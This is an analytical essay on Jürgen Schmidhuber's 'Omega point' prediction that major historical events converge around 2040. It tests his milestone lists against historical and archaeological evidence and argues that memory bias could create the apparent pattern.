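# Schmidhuber's Omega point and the suspicion that memory makes history seem to converge

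## Schmidhuber's claim that history converges around 2040

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber uses the term "Omega point" for a date around 2040 at which the gaps between the major events of human history would shrink to zero. He listed the events that fill the main chapters of history books, from the spread of modern humans out of Africa to the World Wide Web, and argued that each gap is about half as long as the one before. Gaps that keep halving add up to a finite total, however many there are, so if the pattern held, infinitely many major events would have to happen before about 2040.

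Schmidhuber works at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA and at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia. He is best known for long short-term memory (LSTM), a neural network for sequences such as speech and text. By 2017, phones and translation services were using LSTM on a vast scale. According to his university biography, USI's *Juergen Schmidhuber*, his main goal since the age of about 15 has been to build a self-improving AI smarter than himself and then retire.

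### The essays

The idea first appeared as an aside at the end of *The New AI* (2003), Schmidhuber's technical survey of general-purpose learning algorithms. He gave a short list of the greatest moments in computing and guessed that it was heading towards an "Omega point" around 2040. He called the guess naive, speculative and "driven by wishful thinking".

In 2006 he extended the argument from computing to all of human history in the essay "New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History", published by Springer in 2007. He gave a fuller version of the essay's list in *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), written for an anniversary summit at Monte Verità in Switzerland. The 75 years run from Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper on the limits of proof, which Schmidhuber regards as the start of AI theory. Schmidhuber (2012) updated the "New Millennium" essay for the collection *Singularity Hypotheses*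 and kept the claim that the intervals are "apparently converging to zero within the next few decades".

In a reply printed in that collection, Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello denied that the spacing of past breakthroughs implies anything about the arrival of Omega, and they accused Schmidhuber of picking advances that suit his own kind of AI. Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, still put Omega at about 2040, using a longer list that starts at the Big Bang and divides the time left before Omega by four at each step. He repeated that date at the end of 2025.

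In the anniversary essay, Schmidhuber separates trivial predictions, which extend a current trend, from nontrivial ones, which concern breakthroughs that almost nobody expects, as almost nobody in 1985 expected the Web. Computing speed allowed a trivial prediction. Computers were getting about 1,000 times faster per decade, so by 2031 they would be at least a million times faster than in 2006. Supercomputers in 2006 had roughly one percent of the raw power of a human brain, so those of 2031 would have the power of 10,000 brains. Nobody can work out the content of a nontrivial breakthrough in advance, but Schmidhuber looked for a pattern in past breakthroughs because he reasoned that, if they follow a rhythm, one might at least predict when the next will come.

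### "Omega" and "singularity"

Schmidhuber took the name "Omega" from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the French Jesuit and palaeontologist, who used it for the point at which, in Schmidhuber's paraphrase, humanity will reach its next level. Schmidhuber also writes that it sounds better than "singularity" and a bit like "Oh my God".

The rival term, "singularity", comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains. Schmidhuber credits the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam with the phrase "historic singularity" in the 1950s, and Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, with popularising it. According to the encyclopedia article *Technological singularity*, Vinge predicted in his 1993 essay "The Coming Technological Singularity" that the human era would end as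 a new superintelligence kept upgrading itself and advanced technology at a rate people could not comprehend. Later definitions vary, but they share the idea of a point at which technological change becomes too fast to foresee or follow. Schmidhuber uses "Omega point" and "historic singularity" for the same date.

Schmidhuber's expectations for that date are close to Vinge's. The mechanism he had in mind in 2006 was the Gödel machine, his design for a program that rewrites its code whenever it has proved that the rewrite will serve its goal better. He asked whether practical versions of it might set off a runaway evolution of "superminds" around 2030, with more unpredictable revolutions in the last decade before Omega than in all the millennia before.

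In Schmidhuber's account, time continues after Omega. "Maybe it's just human-dominated history that will end," he wrote in 2022. AIs that invent their own goals would keep improving themselves up to the limits of computability and physics. Most of them would leave Earth for the richer resources of space, and their self-replicating robot factories would transform the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years.

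### Four dates in computing and the arithmetic of halving

The list of 2003 is short enough to check by hand. Schmidhuber named four moments:

- 1623: Wilhelm Schickard builds the first mechanical calculator.
- 1834–1840: Charles Babbage conceives a programmable computer.
- 1931–1941: Gödel, and after him Alan Turing, work out the theory of universal programming languages and the limits of computation, and Konrad Zuse completes the first working programmable computer.
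- 1990: Tim Berners-Lee creates the World Wide Web.

The gaps are roughly two centuries, one century and half a century. Schmidhuber left out the tubes, transistors and chips that came between Zuse and the Web because he considered them "rather predictable, incremental progress". Since each gap was about half the previous one, he expected the next radical change a quarter of a century after the Web, by 2015. Common estimates also had the fastest computers matching the brain in raw computing power by then. He was confident that this upheaval, "if any", would involve universal learning algorithms and searches like those of the Gödel machine.

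To get from there to Omega takes one sum. Call the last completed interval *d*. If each interval is half the one before, the intervals still to come are *d*/2, *d*/4, *d*/8 and so on, and

*d*/2 + *d*/4 + *d*/8 + … = *d*.

Each new term covers half of the remaining distance, so the total approaches *d* but never passes it. The convergence date, when the intervals shrink to zero, is therefore the date of the last event plus the last interval. In Schmidhuber's round numbers, the last event is in 1990 and the last interval is 50 years, which gives 2040.

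Any two neighbouring events are enough for an estimate, and so the three gaps provide a small test of the series. Take 1835 for Babbage and 1935 as a midpoint for the stretch from Gödel to Zuse:

| Pair of events | Interval | Convergence date |
|---|---|---|
| Schickard 1623, Babbage 1835 | 212 years | 1835 + 212 = 2047 |
| Babbage 1835, Gödel to Zuse 1935 | 100 years | 1935 + 100 = 2035 |
| Gödel to Zuse 1935, the Web 1990 | 55 years | 1990 + 55 = 2045 |

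The three estimates fall within twelve years of each other, which looks impressive for a series that covers almost four centuries, but they depend on using the midpoint to date the third moment. If the third moment is dated to Gödel's paper of 1931, the last two estimates become 2027 and 2049, and if it is dated to Zuse's machine of 1941, they become 2047 and 2039.

They also depend on the factor of one half. If every interval is *r* times the one before, with *r* below 1, the intervals still to come add up to *d* × *r*/(1 − *r*). This sum is *d* when *r* = 1/2 and 1.5*d* when *r* = 0.6. With *r* = 0.6, a last interval of 50 years ending in 1990 would put the convergence in 2065.

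### The milestone list

Schmidhuber changed the procedure for his longer list of 2006. He set Omega at 2040 and measured backwards in lifetimes of 80 years. Many people have reached that age throughout recorded history, although child mortality kept the average much lower. The first milestone is 2⁹, or 512, lifetimes before Omega, and each later one is half as far from Omega as the one before. The table follows the fuller version in Schmidhuber's anniversary essay and adds the calendar date that each step implies.

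| Lifetimes before Omega | Years before 2040 | Implied date | Schmidhuber's milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁹ (512) | 40,960 | 38,900 BC | Modern humans start to colonise the world from Africa |
| 2⁸ (256) | 20,480 | 18,400 BC | Bow and arrow; a revolution in hunting |
| 2⁷ (128) | 10,240 | 8200 BC | Agriculture, permanent settlements, beginnings of civilisation |
| 2⁶ (64) | 5,120 | 3100 BC | First high civilisations, in Sumer and Egypt; writing |
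| 2⁵ (32) | 2,560 | 520 BC | Greek democracy, science, art and philosophy; the Old Testament; major Asian religions; high civilisations in China and India |
| 2⁴ (16) | 1,280 | AD 760 | Book printing in China; Islamic science and culture start to spread |
| 2³ (8) | 640 | 1400 | Mongol Empire; guns; Chinese and European voyages; Renaissance, Western printing, Reformation; start of the Scientific Revolution |
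| 2² (4) | 320 | 1720 | Enlightenment; first flying machines; first steam engines |
| 2 | 160 | 1880 | Combustion engines, cheap electricity, modern chemistry; germ theory, genetics and evolution; European colonialism at its peak |
| 1 | 80 | 1960 | Post-war society and pop culture; nuclear stalemate; population explosion at its peak; spacecraft, commercial computers, structure of DNA |
| 1/2 | 40 | 2000 | End of the Cold War; personal computers and the Web; a mathematical theory of universal AI |
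| 1/4 | 20 | 2020 | Forecast: many computers have much more raw computing power than a human brain |
| 1/8 | 10 | 2030 | Forecast, put as a question: self-improving superminds begin a runaway evolution |

The list ends with an ellipsis because the series has no last member. Schmidhuber asks the reader to attach "an error bar of not much more than 10 percent" to each date. If the percentage applies to the distance from Omega, as the layout of the list suggests, the error bar is about 4,000 years either way for the first milestone and about 4 years for the one at 2000.

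The rule from the computing series works here too: 1880 to 1960 is 80 years, and 1960 plus 80 is 2040. Every pair of rows gives the same date, but this isn't evidence for it, because Schmidhuber built the scale backward from 2040. Any evidence would have to come from how closely real events match the scale. Schmidhuber himself advised treating the list with some skepticism, because he hoped to live to see Omega and because people may devote more memory to recent events.

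### Hyperbolic growth under an exponential name

Schmidhuber says that the intervals between events decline exponentially and that, in the later history, events lie on "a timeline of exponential speed up". The first description is correct, because each interval is half the one before it. But because the intervals keep shrinking, the number of events per year grows faster than any exponential.

To see this, count the milestones. Under exact halving from a first milestone *T* years before Omega, the number of further milestones up to a year *t* is

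*N*(*t*) = log₂( *T* / (Ω − *t*) ),

and the rate at which new ones arrive is proportional to 1/(Ω − *t*). That curve is a hyperbola. The rate doubles whenever the time left before Omega halves, so it doubles between 1880 and 1960, again by 2000, again by 2020 and again by 2030. The doubling time itself keeps shrinking, and at Omega the formula divides by zero.

An exponential has a fixed doubling time. If the rate of major events doubled every 80 years from 1880, it would be twice its 1960 level in 2040 and four times that level in 2120. The gap between events would keep shrinking but would never reach zero. Slate Star Codex Abridged's *1960* draws the same distinction for the size of the world economy. A doubling time that falls toward zero marks hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a particular date.

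So the convergence date depends on the acceleration being hyperbolic. If history is only speeding up exponentially, there is no reason to expect an Omega in 2040 or any other year. Any constant shrinking factor below 1 will produce an Omega, whether the intervals fall by half each time or by a tenth. But the factor has to stay constant right to the end, and in real history it could not. In the computing series, the sixth breakthrough after the Web would follow the fifth by about nine months, and the fifteenth would follow the fourteenth by about half a day. Nobody could tell two historic revolutions apart when they were that close together. Even someone who accepts the pattern has to treat 2040 as an extrapolation and expect the pattern to break down some time before then.

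## How well the milestones fit and what fixes the date

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber gives each date a tolerance of about 10 percent, again measured as a share of the date's distance from 2040. This tolerance makes it possible to test his 2006 list against outside evidence.

### The older entries

The bow and arrow has the worst date on the list. Schmidhuber puts it 20,480 years before 2040, so with the tolerance it should be between about 18,400 and 22,500 years old. At Sibudu, a rock shelter in South Africa, archaeologists found small stone points about 64,000 years old, with breakage and traces of glue that suggest arrowheads. At Grotte Mandrin in southern France, Laure Metz and colleagues described in 2023 points about 54,000 years old, some so light that they could hardly have wounded an animal unless shot from a bow. No bow survives from either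 site, and the oldest surviving arrows are only about 12,000 years old, so researchers have to infer the earlier bows from the stone points. But even the Mandrin points are more than twice as old as the upper limit of Schmidhuber's range. His date was reasonable in 2006, before either result appeared.

Mandrin also counts against the first entry. Modern humans made those points in France 54,000 years ago, but the list dates the start of their spread from Africa to about 41,000 years ago, or 45,000 at the earliest. Most geneticists date the main expansion to between 70,000 and 50,000 years ago.

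The next four entries fit much better. Farmers in the Near East were growing domesticated wheat by about 8500 BC, close to the listed 8200 BC, although some hunter-gatherers there had settled in villages thousands of years earlier. Writing appeared in Sumer and Egypt shortly before the listed 3100 BC. Athens became a democracy in 508 BC, twelve years after the listed 520 BC. The oldest dated printed book, a Chinese scroll of 868, is within the allowed 128 years of the listed 760. All four entries are famous turning points and easy to justify including. So far, the scale fits recorded history rather well but prehistory badly.

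### The entry for 1400

The tolerance for this entry is 64 years, which gives a range from 1336 to 1464. Schmidhuber lists eight developments for it. Genghis Khan founded the Mongol Empire in 1206, and Chinese gunsmiths were making guns later that century. The great Chinese fleets sailed from 1405 to 1433, Gutenberg was printing by about 1450, and Columbus crossed the Atlantic in 1492. Luther began the Reformation in 1517, and historians often start the Scientific Revolution with Copernicus's book of 1543. Only the Chinese voyages, Gutenberg's printing and part of the Renaissance, the eighth development, fall inside the range.

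Each entry is half as far from Omega as the one before it, so a date belongs to an entry if their distances from Omega differ by a factor of less than √2. On this scale, everything from about 1135 to 1587 is closest to the 1400 entry. The events Schmidhuber lists for that entry run from 1206 to 1543, about three-quarters of the range. An entry this wide could have included almost any major event of the period.

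Schmidhuber could fairly answer that he set out to match the main chapters of history books, which do cover centuries. But he never says whether a chapter's beginning, middle or end should fall on the scale.

### What fixes 2040

Each entry, taken alone, gives an estimate of Omega: the date of the event plus its listed distance. The tolerance carries over to the estimate. If every event happened exactly on its listed date, the entries would allow these ranges:

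| Listed date | Distance from 2040 | Tolerance | Omega could fall between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3100 BC | 5,120 years | 512 years | 1528 and 2552 |
| 1400 | 640 years | 64 years | 1976 and 2104 |
| 1720 | 320 years | 32 years | 2008 and 2072 |
| 1880 | 160 years | 16 years | 2024 and 2056 |
| 1960 | 80 years | 8 years | 2032 and 2048 |
| 2000 | 40 years | 4 years | 2036 and 2044 |

Every entry from 1400 back is compatible even with an Omega in 2006, an absurd date because that was the year of the essay. Those forty thousand years of history therefore add almost nothing to the choice of 2040, which rests on the last two or three entries. These are the hardest to judge, because nobody knows which events of the past 80 years will count as milestones. Schmidhuber concedes in the anniversary essay that the long-term significance of an event is harder to judge the more recent it is.

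The events in those entries also have firm dates, and most of the dates are too early. The first commercial computers went on sale in 1951, James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953, and the first satellite flew in 1957. Adding 80 years gives 2031, 2033 and 2037. In the entry for 2000, the Web dates from 1990 and the Cold War ended between 1989 and 1991, so adding 40 years gives about 2030. The only item in that entry clearly within its four-year tolerance is the mathematical theory of universal AI, which Marcus Hutter published in 2000 while working under one of Schmidhuber's research grants.

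The Web shows the problem most clearly, because the essay dates it to 1990 in the computing series and to about 2000 in the list. The computing series dates machines by their invention, though 2000 is defensible as the time when the Web had changed daily life. A shift of ten years matters a great deal when only 40 remain before Omega. In the essay's introduction, Schmidhuber expects Omega "between 2030 and 2040", which summarizes his evidence better than the single year he uses later.

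That introduction also supports the date by predicting that, around Omega, individual machines would approach the raw computing power of all human brains combined. In 2006 Schmidhuber assumed a thousandfold gain per decade, starting from supercomputers with one percent of a brain's computing power. For some 6.6 billion brains, that gives about 2045. In his later history of AI, he puts the long-run gain in computing per unit of money at tenfold every five years, or a hundredfold per decade. At that rate the same calculation gives about 2065, or sooner if the owners of the largest machines keep spending more, but he kept Omega at 2040.

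### The list built on quarters

Schmidhuber dates his second list to 2014. He takes the 13.8 billion years since the Big Bang, divides by four, looks for an important event that many years before 2040, and divides again. The table gives the exact quotients, which he rounds.

| Years before 2040 | Schmidhuber's milestone |
|---|---|
| 13.8 billion | Big Bang |
| 3.45 billion | Life on Earth |
| 863 million | Animal-like, mobile life |
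| 216 million | Mammals |
| 53.9 million | Primates |
| 13.5 million | Hominids |
| 3.37 million | Stone tools |
| 842,000 | Controlled fire |
| 211,000 | Anatomically modern humans become prominent |
| 52,600 | Behaviourally modern humans, who start colonising the world |
| 13,200 | Agriculture, domesticated animals, first settlements |
| 3,290 | First population explosion, in the Iron Age |
| 823 | Guns, cannons and rockets in China |
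| 206 | Industrial revolution, telephone, germ theory, fertiliser |
| 51 | End of the Cold War, mobile phones, the Web, start of modern AI |
| 13 | Forecast: cheap AIs with the power of a human brain |

Some of these milestones fit the evidence well. The oldest known stone tools are about 3.3 million years old, and early mammals date from roughly 220 million years ago. Others fit less well. The oldest clear fossils of moving animals are less than 600 million years old. Fossils from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, which most specialists class as early *Homo sapiens*, are about 300,000 years old, though the word "prominent" makes Schmidhuber's claim less exact.

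Every date on the quarters list from 52,600 years before Omega onwards is about 1.29 times as far from Omega as the nearest date on the halving list. The 10 percent ranges around the two dates therefore never overlap, and no event can fall within both. Agriculture should begin between 9,200 and 11,300 years before Omega according to the halving list, but between 11,800 and 14,500 according to the quarters list. On the quarters list, the date for guns in China shifts from about 1400 to the 13th century, and the date for the Web from about 2000 to about 1990. Both new dates are closer to when the events happened, but they belong to a different scale, and Omega is still 2040.

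The new scale omits some of the strongest entries from 2006. Writing, which Schmidhuber had called "the most important invention of recorded history", falls between agriculture and the Iron Age and is left out. Greek science and the printing press are also missing. Schmidhuber seems to have dropped these entries because they didn't fit the scale, rather than because he had changed his mind about what matters.

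Schmidhuber presents the cosmic reach of this pattern as new and wrongly says that earlier published patterns covered "at most millennia". Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, published a list in 2002 that starts at the Big Bang, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's charts in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) go back billions of years. Schmidhuber had cited Kurzweil's book in his 2006 essay.

The revision of December 2025 keeps that claim, along with the quarters and the year 2040. Schmidhuber now puts the next step at about 2029 instead of 2030, although 13 years before 2040 is 2027. He also adds a short version that divides by 4⁵, or roughly 1,000, each time. It keeps only the Big Bang, the first hominids and the start of civilisation, which he places 13 billion, 13 million and 13,000 years back. It ends with a coming period of 13 years that may bring more "subjective change" than all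 the rest. The 13 recurs because dividing any number by about 1,000 keeps its leading digits. The entry for 1990 now lists eight advances that he credits to his own group in 1990 and 1991.

### The freedom to choose events and ratios

A tolerance of 10 percent sounds strict. On a halving scale, though, the window around each date runs from 0.9 to 1.1 times its distance from Omega, and

log₂(1.1/0.9) ≈ 0.29.

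The windows therefore cover 29 percent of the scale, and an event placed on it at random has a 29 percent chance of hitting one. But the author of a list doesn't take events at random. Suppose that history offers him *m* candidates for each halving, scattered evenly on the logarithmic scale. The chance that at least one of them falls in a given window is

1 − 0.71ᵐ,

which is 82 percent for five candidates and 97 percent for ten. With ten, he could fill all eleven of the past dates on the 2006 list about seven times out of ten. Ten is hardly generous, given that the entry for 1400 alone holds eight. Quarters are no harder to satisfy. The windows cover only half as much of that scale, but each step is twice as long and has twice as many candidates.

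The calculation assumes that the candidates crowd together towards the present. If they were spread evenly over calendar time, the narrow windows of the last two centuries would be empty. So the lists are evidence that the events people now consider major are closer together towards the present. They are much weaker evidence that the intervals shrink by one half or one quarter, or that they reach zero in 2040.

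Schmidhuber's best reply is that he also tried thirds, fifths and harmonic proportions, "but only quarters seem to work". If a loose choice of events could make anything fit, thirds ought to have worked too. He deserves credit for mentioning the failures, but he hasn't published the failed lists, so nobody can see how badly they failed or how hard he looked for events to fill them.

Each extra attempt also makes a lucky success more likely. If a meaningless ratio has a 5 percent chance of looking good, the chance that at least one of four does is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. Counting the halves of 2006 as a fifth attempt raises it to 23 percent. The 5 percent is only an illustration, and the real figure depends on how freely the author picks his events. Also, if only quarters work, the halving list that introduced the argument should not have worked.

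The replies printed with Schmidhuber (2012) do not discuss this arithmetic. Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello accused him of picking advances to suit his own kind of AI and named a rival candidate, IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. They thought it "without question" the greatest AI achievement of the new millennium, but it appears on none of his lists. When specialists disagree this much about one decade of one field, it is hard to see how anyone could settle the last entries of a world history. They also doubted AI itself, giving automatic programming and live debate as things machines could not do, though language models now do both. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher who wrote the other reply, did not discuss the milestones but questioned whether Schmidhuber's benchmark results had much to do with human or animal intelligence.

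### The steps that have come due

The dates of two predicted steps have passed. The first, from the computing series, was a radical change by 2015, when some computers would match a brain in raw power. The hardware part was right by Schmidhuber's own estimate, which gave the fastest supercomputer of 2006 one percent of a brain's power. The fastest of 2015 was about 120 times as fast, which is slightly more than one brain.

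Schmidhuber's prediction of a radical change held up better than his critics might expect. Neural networks took over image recognition after 2012, and in 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. In 2003 few people would have named learning algorithms as the source of the next upheaval in computing, and Schmidhuber did. But he was wrong about the kind of learning algorithm. *The New AI* predicted universal learners and searches like those of the Gödel machine, whereas he now writes that such mathematically optimal AIs are still not practical and that modern AI runs on "suboptimal" neural networks. As an expert in neural networks, he also had reasons to expect progress in learning machines that were unrelated to the series starting in 1623.

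The next milestone on the list is 2020, when many computers were expected to have much more raw power than a brain. The fastest machine of late 2020 was about 1,600 times as fast as the fastest of 2006, or roughly 16 brains by the same measure. A thousandfold gain per decade would have given about 160 brains. The forecast held for the fastest machines, though whether "many" computers reached that level is debatable. But the forecast extended a known hardware trend, so it was trivial in Schmidhuber's own terms, and its success is little evidence that revolutions follow a rhythm.

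The steps of 2015 and 2020 could hardly both have failed, because with a tolerance of 10 percent the first covers mid-2012 to mid-2017 and the second covers 2018 to the start of 2022. Together they leave out only half a year in almost a decade. The image-recognition breakthrough, AlphaGo and the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) fall in the first window. The Covid-19 pandemic and GPT-3 fall in the second, and ChatGPT misses it by less than a year. The quarters list has no step between 1990 and the late 2020s, so none of these events counts as a milestone on that scale.

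The next step on that list is due now. Exact division puts it in early 2027, with a window from the end of 2025 to the spring of 2028. Both of the years Schmidhuber has published for it fall outside that window. He describes it as the time when "many predict" that cheap AIs will have the power of a human brain, but he does not say which machine would meet that description or what would show that the prediction had failed.

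## The suspicion that memory creates the pattern

The freedom to choose events explains how a list can be made to fit a scale, but not why the events that people consider major crowd towards their own time. Schmidhuber himself suggested that the crowding may come from the way people remember the past. He raised this possibility in the abstract of the 2006 essay and kept it in the abstract of the 2012 update. The 2006 essay closes with three cautions.

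### The three cautions

Schmidhuber, born in 1963, admits that he would very much like to witness Omega and shouldn't expect to live long past 2040. He would be 77 that year, just short of one of his 80-year lifetimes. He concedes that this may lead him to find patterns "that fit his desires" and to overlook others. His motive suggests which way he would lean when he had leeway in choosing events, though it doesn't make the pattern false.

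Kurzweil supported his forecast with lists drawn up by various historians. Schmidhuber objects that these historians are all contemporary, so they presumably share a bias. Combining their lists cancels out individual quirks, but not an error they all make because they look back from the same few decades. The objection applies equally to Schmidhuber's own list, which follows modern history books.

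Schmidhuber's last and most far-reaching caution is that both individuals and societies may give "constant amounts of memory space" to time spans that grow exponentially longer the further back they lie. Events from two to four lifetimes ago would then get about as much room as events from four to eight lifetimes ago. He adds that this may be why there have always been plenty of prophets announcing the end.

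In the anniversary essay, Schmidhuber repeated the personal caution and the caution about memory but left out the remark on Kurzweil's historians. By the end of 2025, he had reduced the warning beside his timeline to a parenthetical note to take it with a grain of salt.

### A historian in 1525

Schmidhuber imagines a historian writing in 1525 to show how people of another age might have gone wrong. This historian notes Western printing around 1444, the European rediscovery of America 48 years later in 1492, and the Reformation another 24 years later in 1516. The convergence then falls in 1540, whether calculated as 1492 + 48 or 1516 + 24.

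These dates are a little too convenient. But if we use about 1450 for Gutenberg and 1517 for Luther instead, the two estimates become 1534 and 1542, which are still closer together than the three estimates from Schmidhuber's computing series. So a false convergence is easy to construct, at least for someone who picks three events with hindsight.

The example can't show that anyone in 1525 reasoned this way. Some people did expect the world to end. Michael Stifel, a mathematician and follower of Luther, calculated that Judgement Day would come in October 1533, but he worked from numbers he found in the Bible, not from the spacing of events.

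### Henry Adams and the year 1921

The American historian Henry Adams calculated an end point from the pace of history. His essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", dated 1 January 1909, appeared after his death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. Adams took the idea of a phase from physical chemistry. He argued that human thought changes form abruptly once enough force has built up, just as water turns abruptly to steam. The one past change he considered beyond dispute was the break between religious and mechanical thought, which came somewhere between 1500 and 1700 and which he set at 1600.

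Adams then assumed that each phase lasts the square root of the number of years in the phase before.

| Phase | Length in years | End |
|---|---|---|
| Religious | 90,000 | 1600 |
| Mechanical | 300 | 1900 |
| Electric | √300, which Adams rounds to 17.5 | 1917 |
| Ethereal | √17.5, about 4 | 1921 |

In Adams's scheme, thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. After that he could imagine either an indefinitely long standstill or human control of cosmic forces. He also allowed that the Mechanical Phase might last a century longer, which would move the date to about 2025, but he called the difference negligible.

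Taking square roots, unlike halving, gives a result that depends on the unit of time. Measured in centuries, the Mechanical Phase lasts 3 units, the Electric Phase 1.73 and the Ethereal Phase 1.32, so the last phase ends around 2205. Measured in months, it ends by the end of 1905. Repeated square roots also shrink towards one rather than zero, so if Adams had continued his series in years, new phases would have kept arriving about once a year for ever. The figure of 2025 therefore does not support Schmidhuber's 2040.

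Adams resembles the imagined historian of 1525. He saw a great turning point nine years behind him and the climax twelve years ahead. He was 70 when he wrote and would have been 83 in 1921, so the end also lay within a lifespan he might have hoped for, although he was more pessimistic than Schmidhuber.

Adams's example shows that the idea of a convergence close to the author's own time is old, but it is weak evidence for the memory rule. He worked from two boundaries and a formula, and got the 90,000 years by squaring 300, so he had no list of remembered events for memory to distort. He also based part of his case for acceleration on physical quantities such as coal output. He estimated that the forces at society's disposal had grown a thousandfold between 1800 and 1900.

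### How equal memory produces halving intervals

The memory rule makes a precise prediction. Suppose that important events happen at a steady rate of one per decade, and that people remember one event from each span. A writer in 2006 would be left with the following:

| Years before 2006 | Calendar span | Important events | Remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–80 | 1926–1966 | 4 | 1 |
| 80–160 | 1846–1926 | 8 | 1 |
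| 160–320 | 1686–1846 | 16 | 1 |
| 320–640 | 1366–1686 | 32 | 1 |

If the latest event in each span survives, the remembered events fall near 1686, 1846, 1926 and 1966. The intervals between them are 160, 80 and 40 years, so each is half the one before, even in a world where nothing is speeding up. The series converges in 1966 + 40 = 2006, the writer's present.

The result doesn't depend on the 40 years. Whenever one event is *a* years old and the one before it is 2*a* years old, the interval between them is *a*, and adding *a* to the date of the later event gives today. In terms of density, the rule means that the number of remembered events per year of history is proportional to 1/*a*. The total for any doubling of age is then the same, because

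∫ d*x*/*x* from *a* to 2*a* = ln 2,

whatever *a* is. Someone who made the same kind of list in 1900 would find that history converged in 1900.

### Why 2040 and not 2006

Schmidhuber placed Omega 34 years in the future, whereas the memory rule puts the convergence in the year of writing. This difference may not count against the rule, because Schmidhuber fixed Omega before looking for events to match, and his own hopes or the expectations of his contemporaries could have led him to choose a future date. In 2006 he cited Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec for the forecast that computers would far surpass the brain's raw power within a few decades.

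Even without such influences, the rule would rarely give exactly the present as the convergence date, because the remembered event can lie anywhere in its span. If a writer in 2006 remembered something from 1890 and something from 1966, the interval would be 76 years and the convergence date 2042. Other choices would put the date in the past, but nobody publishes a prediction for a date that has already passed, so the lists that become predictions are those that happen to give a future date.

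The recent entries on Schmidhuber's list are a bigger problem for the strict memory rule. In 2006 the milestones for 2000 and 1960 were 6 and 46 years old. Those ages are almost three doublings apart, so under the rule there should be about two more milestones between them, but the list has none.

A small change to the rule removes the difficulty. Suppose that people remember the last few decades about equally well and that the steep thinning starts only further back. A simple formula for this makes the density of remembered events proportional to

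1/(*a* + *s*),

where *s* is a fixed number of years. Now *a* + *s* doubles from one event to the next, and the series converges *s* years after the date of writing. With *s* = 34, a writer in 2006 gets 2000, 1960, 1880, 1720 and so on, which is exactly Schmidhuber's scale.

This match isn't evidence for the softened rule, because *s* could take whatever value made the rule fit. But it does mean we can't tell from Schmidhuber's list alone whether there is a real Omega in 2040 or a steady history combined with a plausible kind of forgetting. The 34 years are evidence against the strict rule only.

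### The 1/*n* rule

The final version of the essay adds what Schmidhuber calls a similar kind of forgetting, in which all events older than *n* units of time together get memory proportional to 1/*n*. He compares this with his Speed Prior, which assigns probabilities to possible data so that everything that takes more than about *n* steps to compute has a total probability of 1/*n*. The June 2006 draft compared the Speed Prior with the memory rule instead. The final version is right to move the comparison, since the formula for the added kind of forgetting has the same form as the Speed Prior's.

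But the 1/*n* rule doesn't produce a halving series. The memory left for events between *n* and 2*n* years old is

1/*n* − 1/(2*n*) = 1/(2*n*),

and for events between 2*n* and 4*n* years old it is 1/(4*n*). Each older doubling gets half as much as the one after it, where the memory rule gives both the same.

The difference is large over the length of Schmidhuber's list. If people remember one event from between 20,480 and 40,960 years ago, then under the 1/*n* rule they remember 512 from between 40 and 80 years ago. The ages of the remembered events follow the sequence *C*, *C*/2, *C*/3, *C*/4 and so on, where *C* is the age of the oldest. The intervals still shrink towards the present, but after the first few, each is only slightly shorter than the one before. If memory works this way, it can explain why history seems to speed up, but not why the intervals seem to halve.

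### Surveys and measured forgetting

Psychologists have asked people which historical events matter most. James Liu and colleagues (2005), in *Social Representations of Events and People in World History Across 12 Cultures*, asked open questions of six Asian and six Western samples. The answers concentrated on the recent past, politics and war, and people named the two World Wars far more often than any other event. James Pennebaker, Darío Páez and Jean-Claude Deschamps (2006), in *The Social Psychology of History*, asked students in several countries for the most important events of the last 10, 100 and 1,000 years. These students also strongly favoured recent events.

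Both surveys support the general suspicion, but almost any kind of forgetting would favour recent events. The memory rule predicts more specifically that people should name about as many events from between 100 and 1,000 years ago as from between 10 and 100 years ago. The dominance of the World Wars doesn't look like memory thinning smoothly with age, since the Second World War had already been over for 60 years in 2005. Liu and colleagues also found that people rarely named scientific or economic developments, which make up much of Schmidhuber's list. The memory behind his list probably comes more from books on science and technology than from what the public recalls.

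Other researchers have measured how attention fades. Cristian Candia and colleagues (2019), in *The Universal Decay of Collective Memory and Attention*, used citations of scientific papers and patents, together with online attention to songs, films and biographies. Year by year, attention followed the sum of two exponential curves,

*C*₁e^(−α*t*) + *C*₂e^(−β*t*).

The fast curve represents communicative memory, which people keep alive by talking, and the slow curve represents cultural memory, which depends on records. Communicative memory lasted longest for biographies (20 to 30 years) and shortest for music (under six years).

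*The rising of collective forgetting and cultural selectivity in inventors and physicists communities* (2020) applies the same two-part model to inventors and physicists and states the model's assumptions. Attention is lost from communicative memory at one constant rate, moves from communicative to cultural memory at another, and is lost from cultural memory at a third. An item is equally likely to lose attention at any moment, however old it is.

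Under the memory rule, forgetting must slow down as events age. If memory is proportional to 1/*a*, where *a* is an event's age, an event 100 years old loses about 1 percent of its remaining share per year, and an event 1,000 years old loses only 0.1 percent. Two exponentials allow one such slowdown, when cultural memory takes over, and after that the percentage lost per year stays constant.

If memory faded along a single exponential curve with an average lifetime of 25 years, 23 percent of all memory would go to events 25 to 50 years old, 12 percent to events 50 to 100 years old, 2 percent to events 100 to 200 years old, and 0.03 percent to events 200 to 400 years old. Two such curves together can approximate the memory rule for a few doublings, but covering 40,000 years would take a series of them, each fading far more slowly than the last.

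The mismatch is different over shorter periods. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) tracks mentions of 2,362 public figures for 400 days after their deaths. The best description was a constant level of attention plus a burst that fell as a power of time. The exponent was 1.34 in the news and 1.54 on Twitter, while the memory rule requires exactly 1. With those exponents, each doubling of time contains only 79 percent as much of the burst as the previous doubling in the news, and 69 percent on Twitter.

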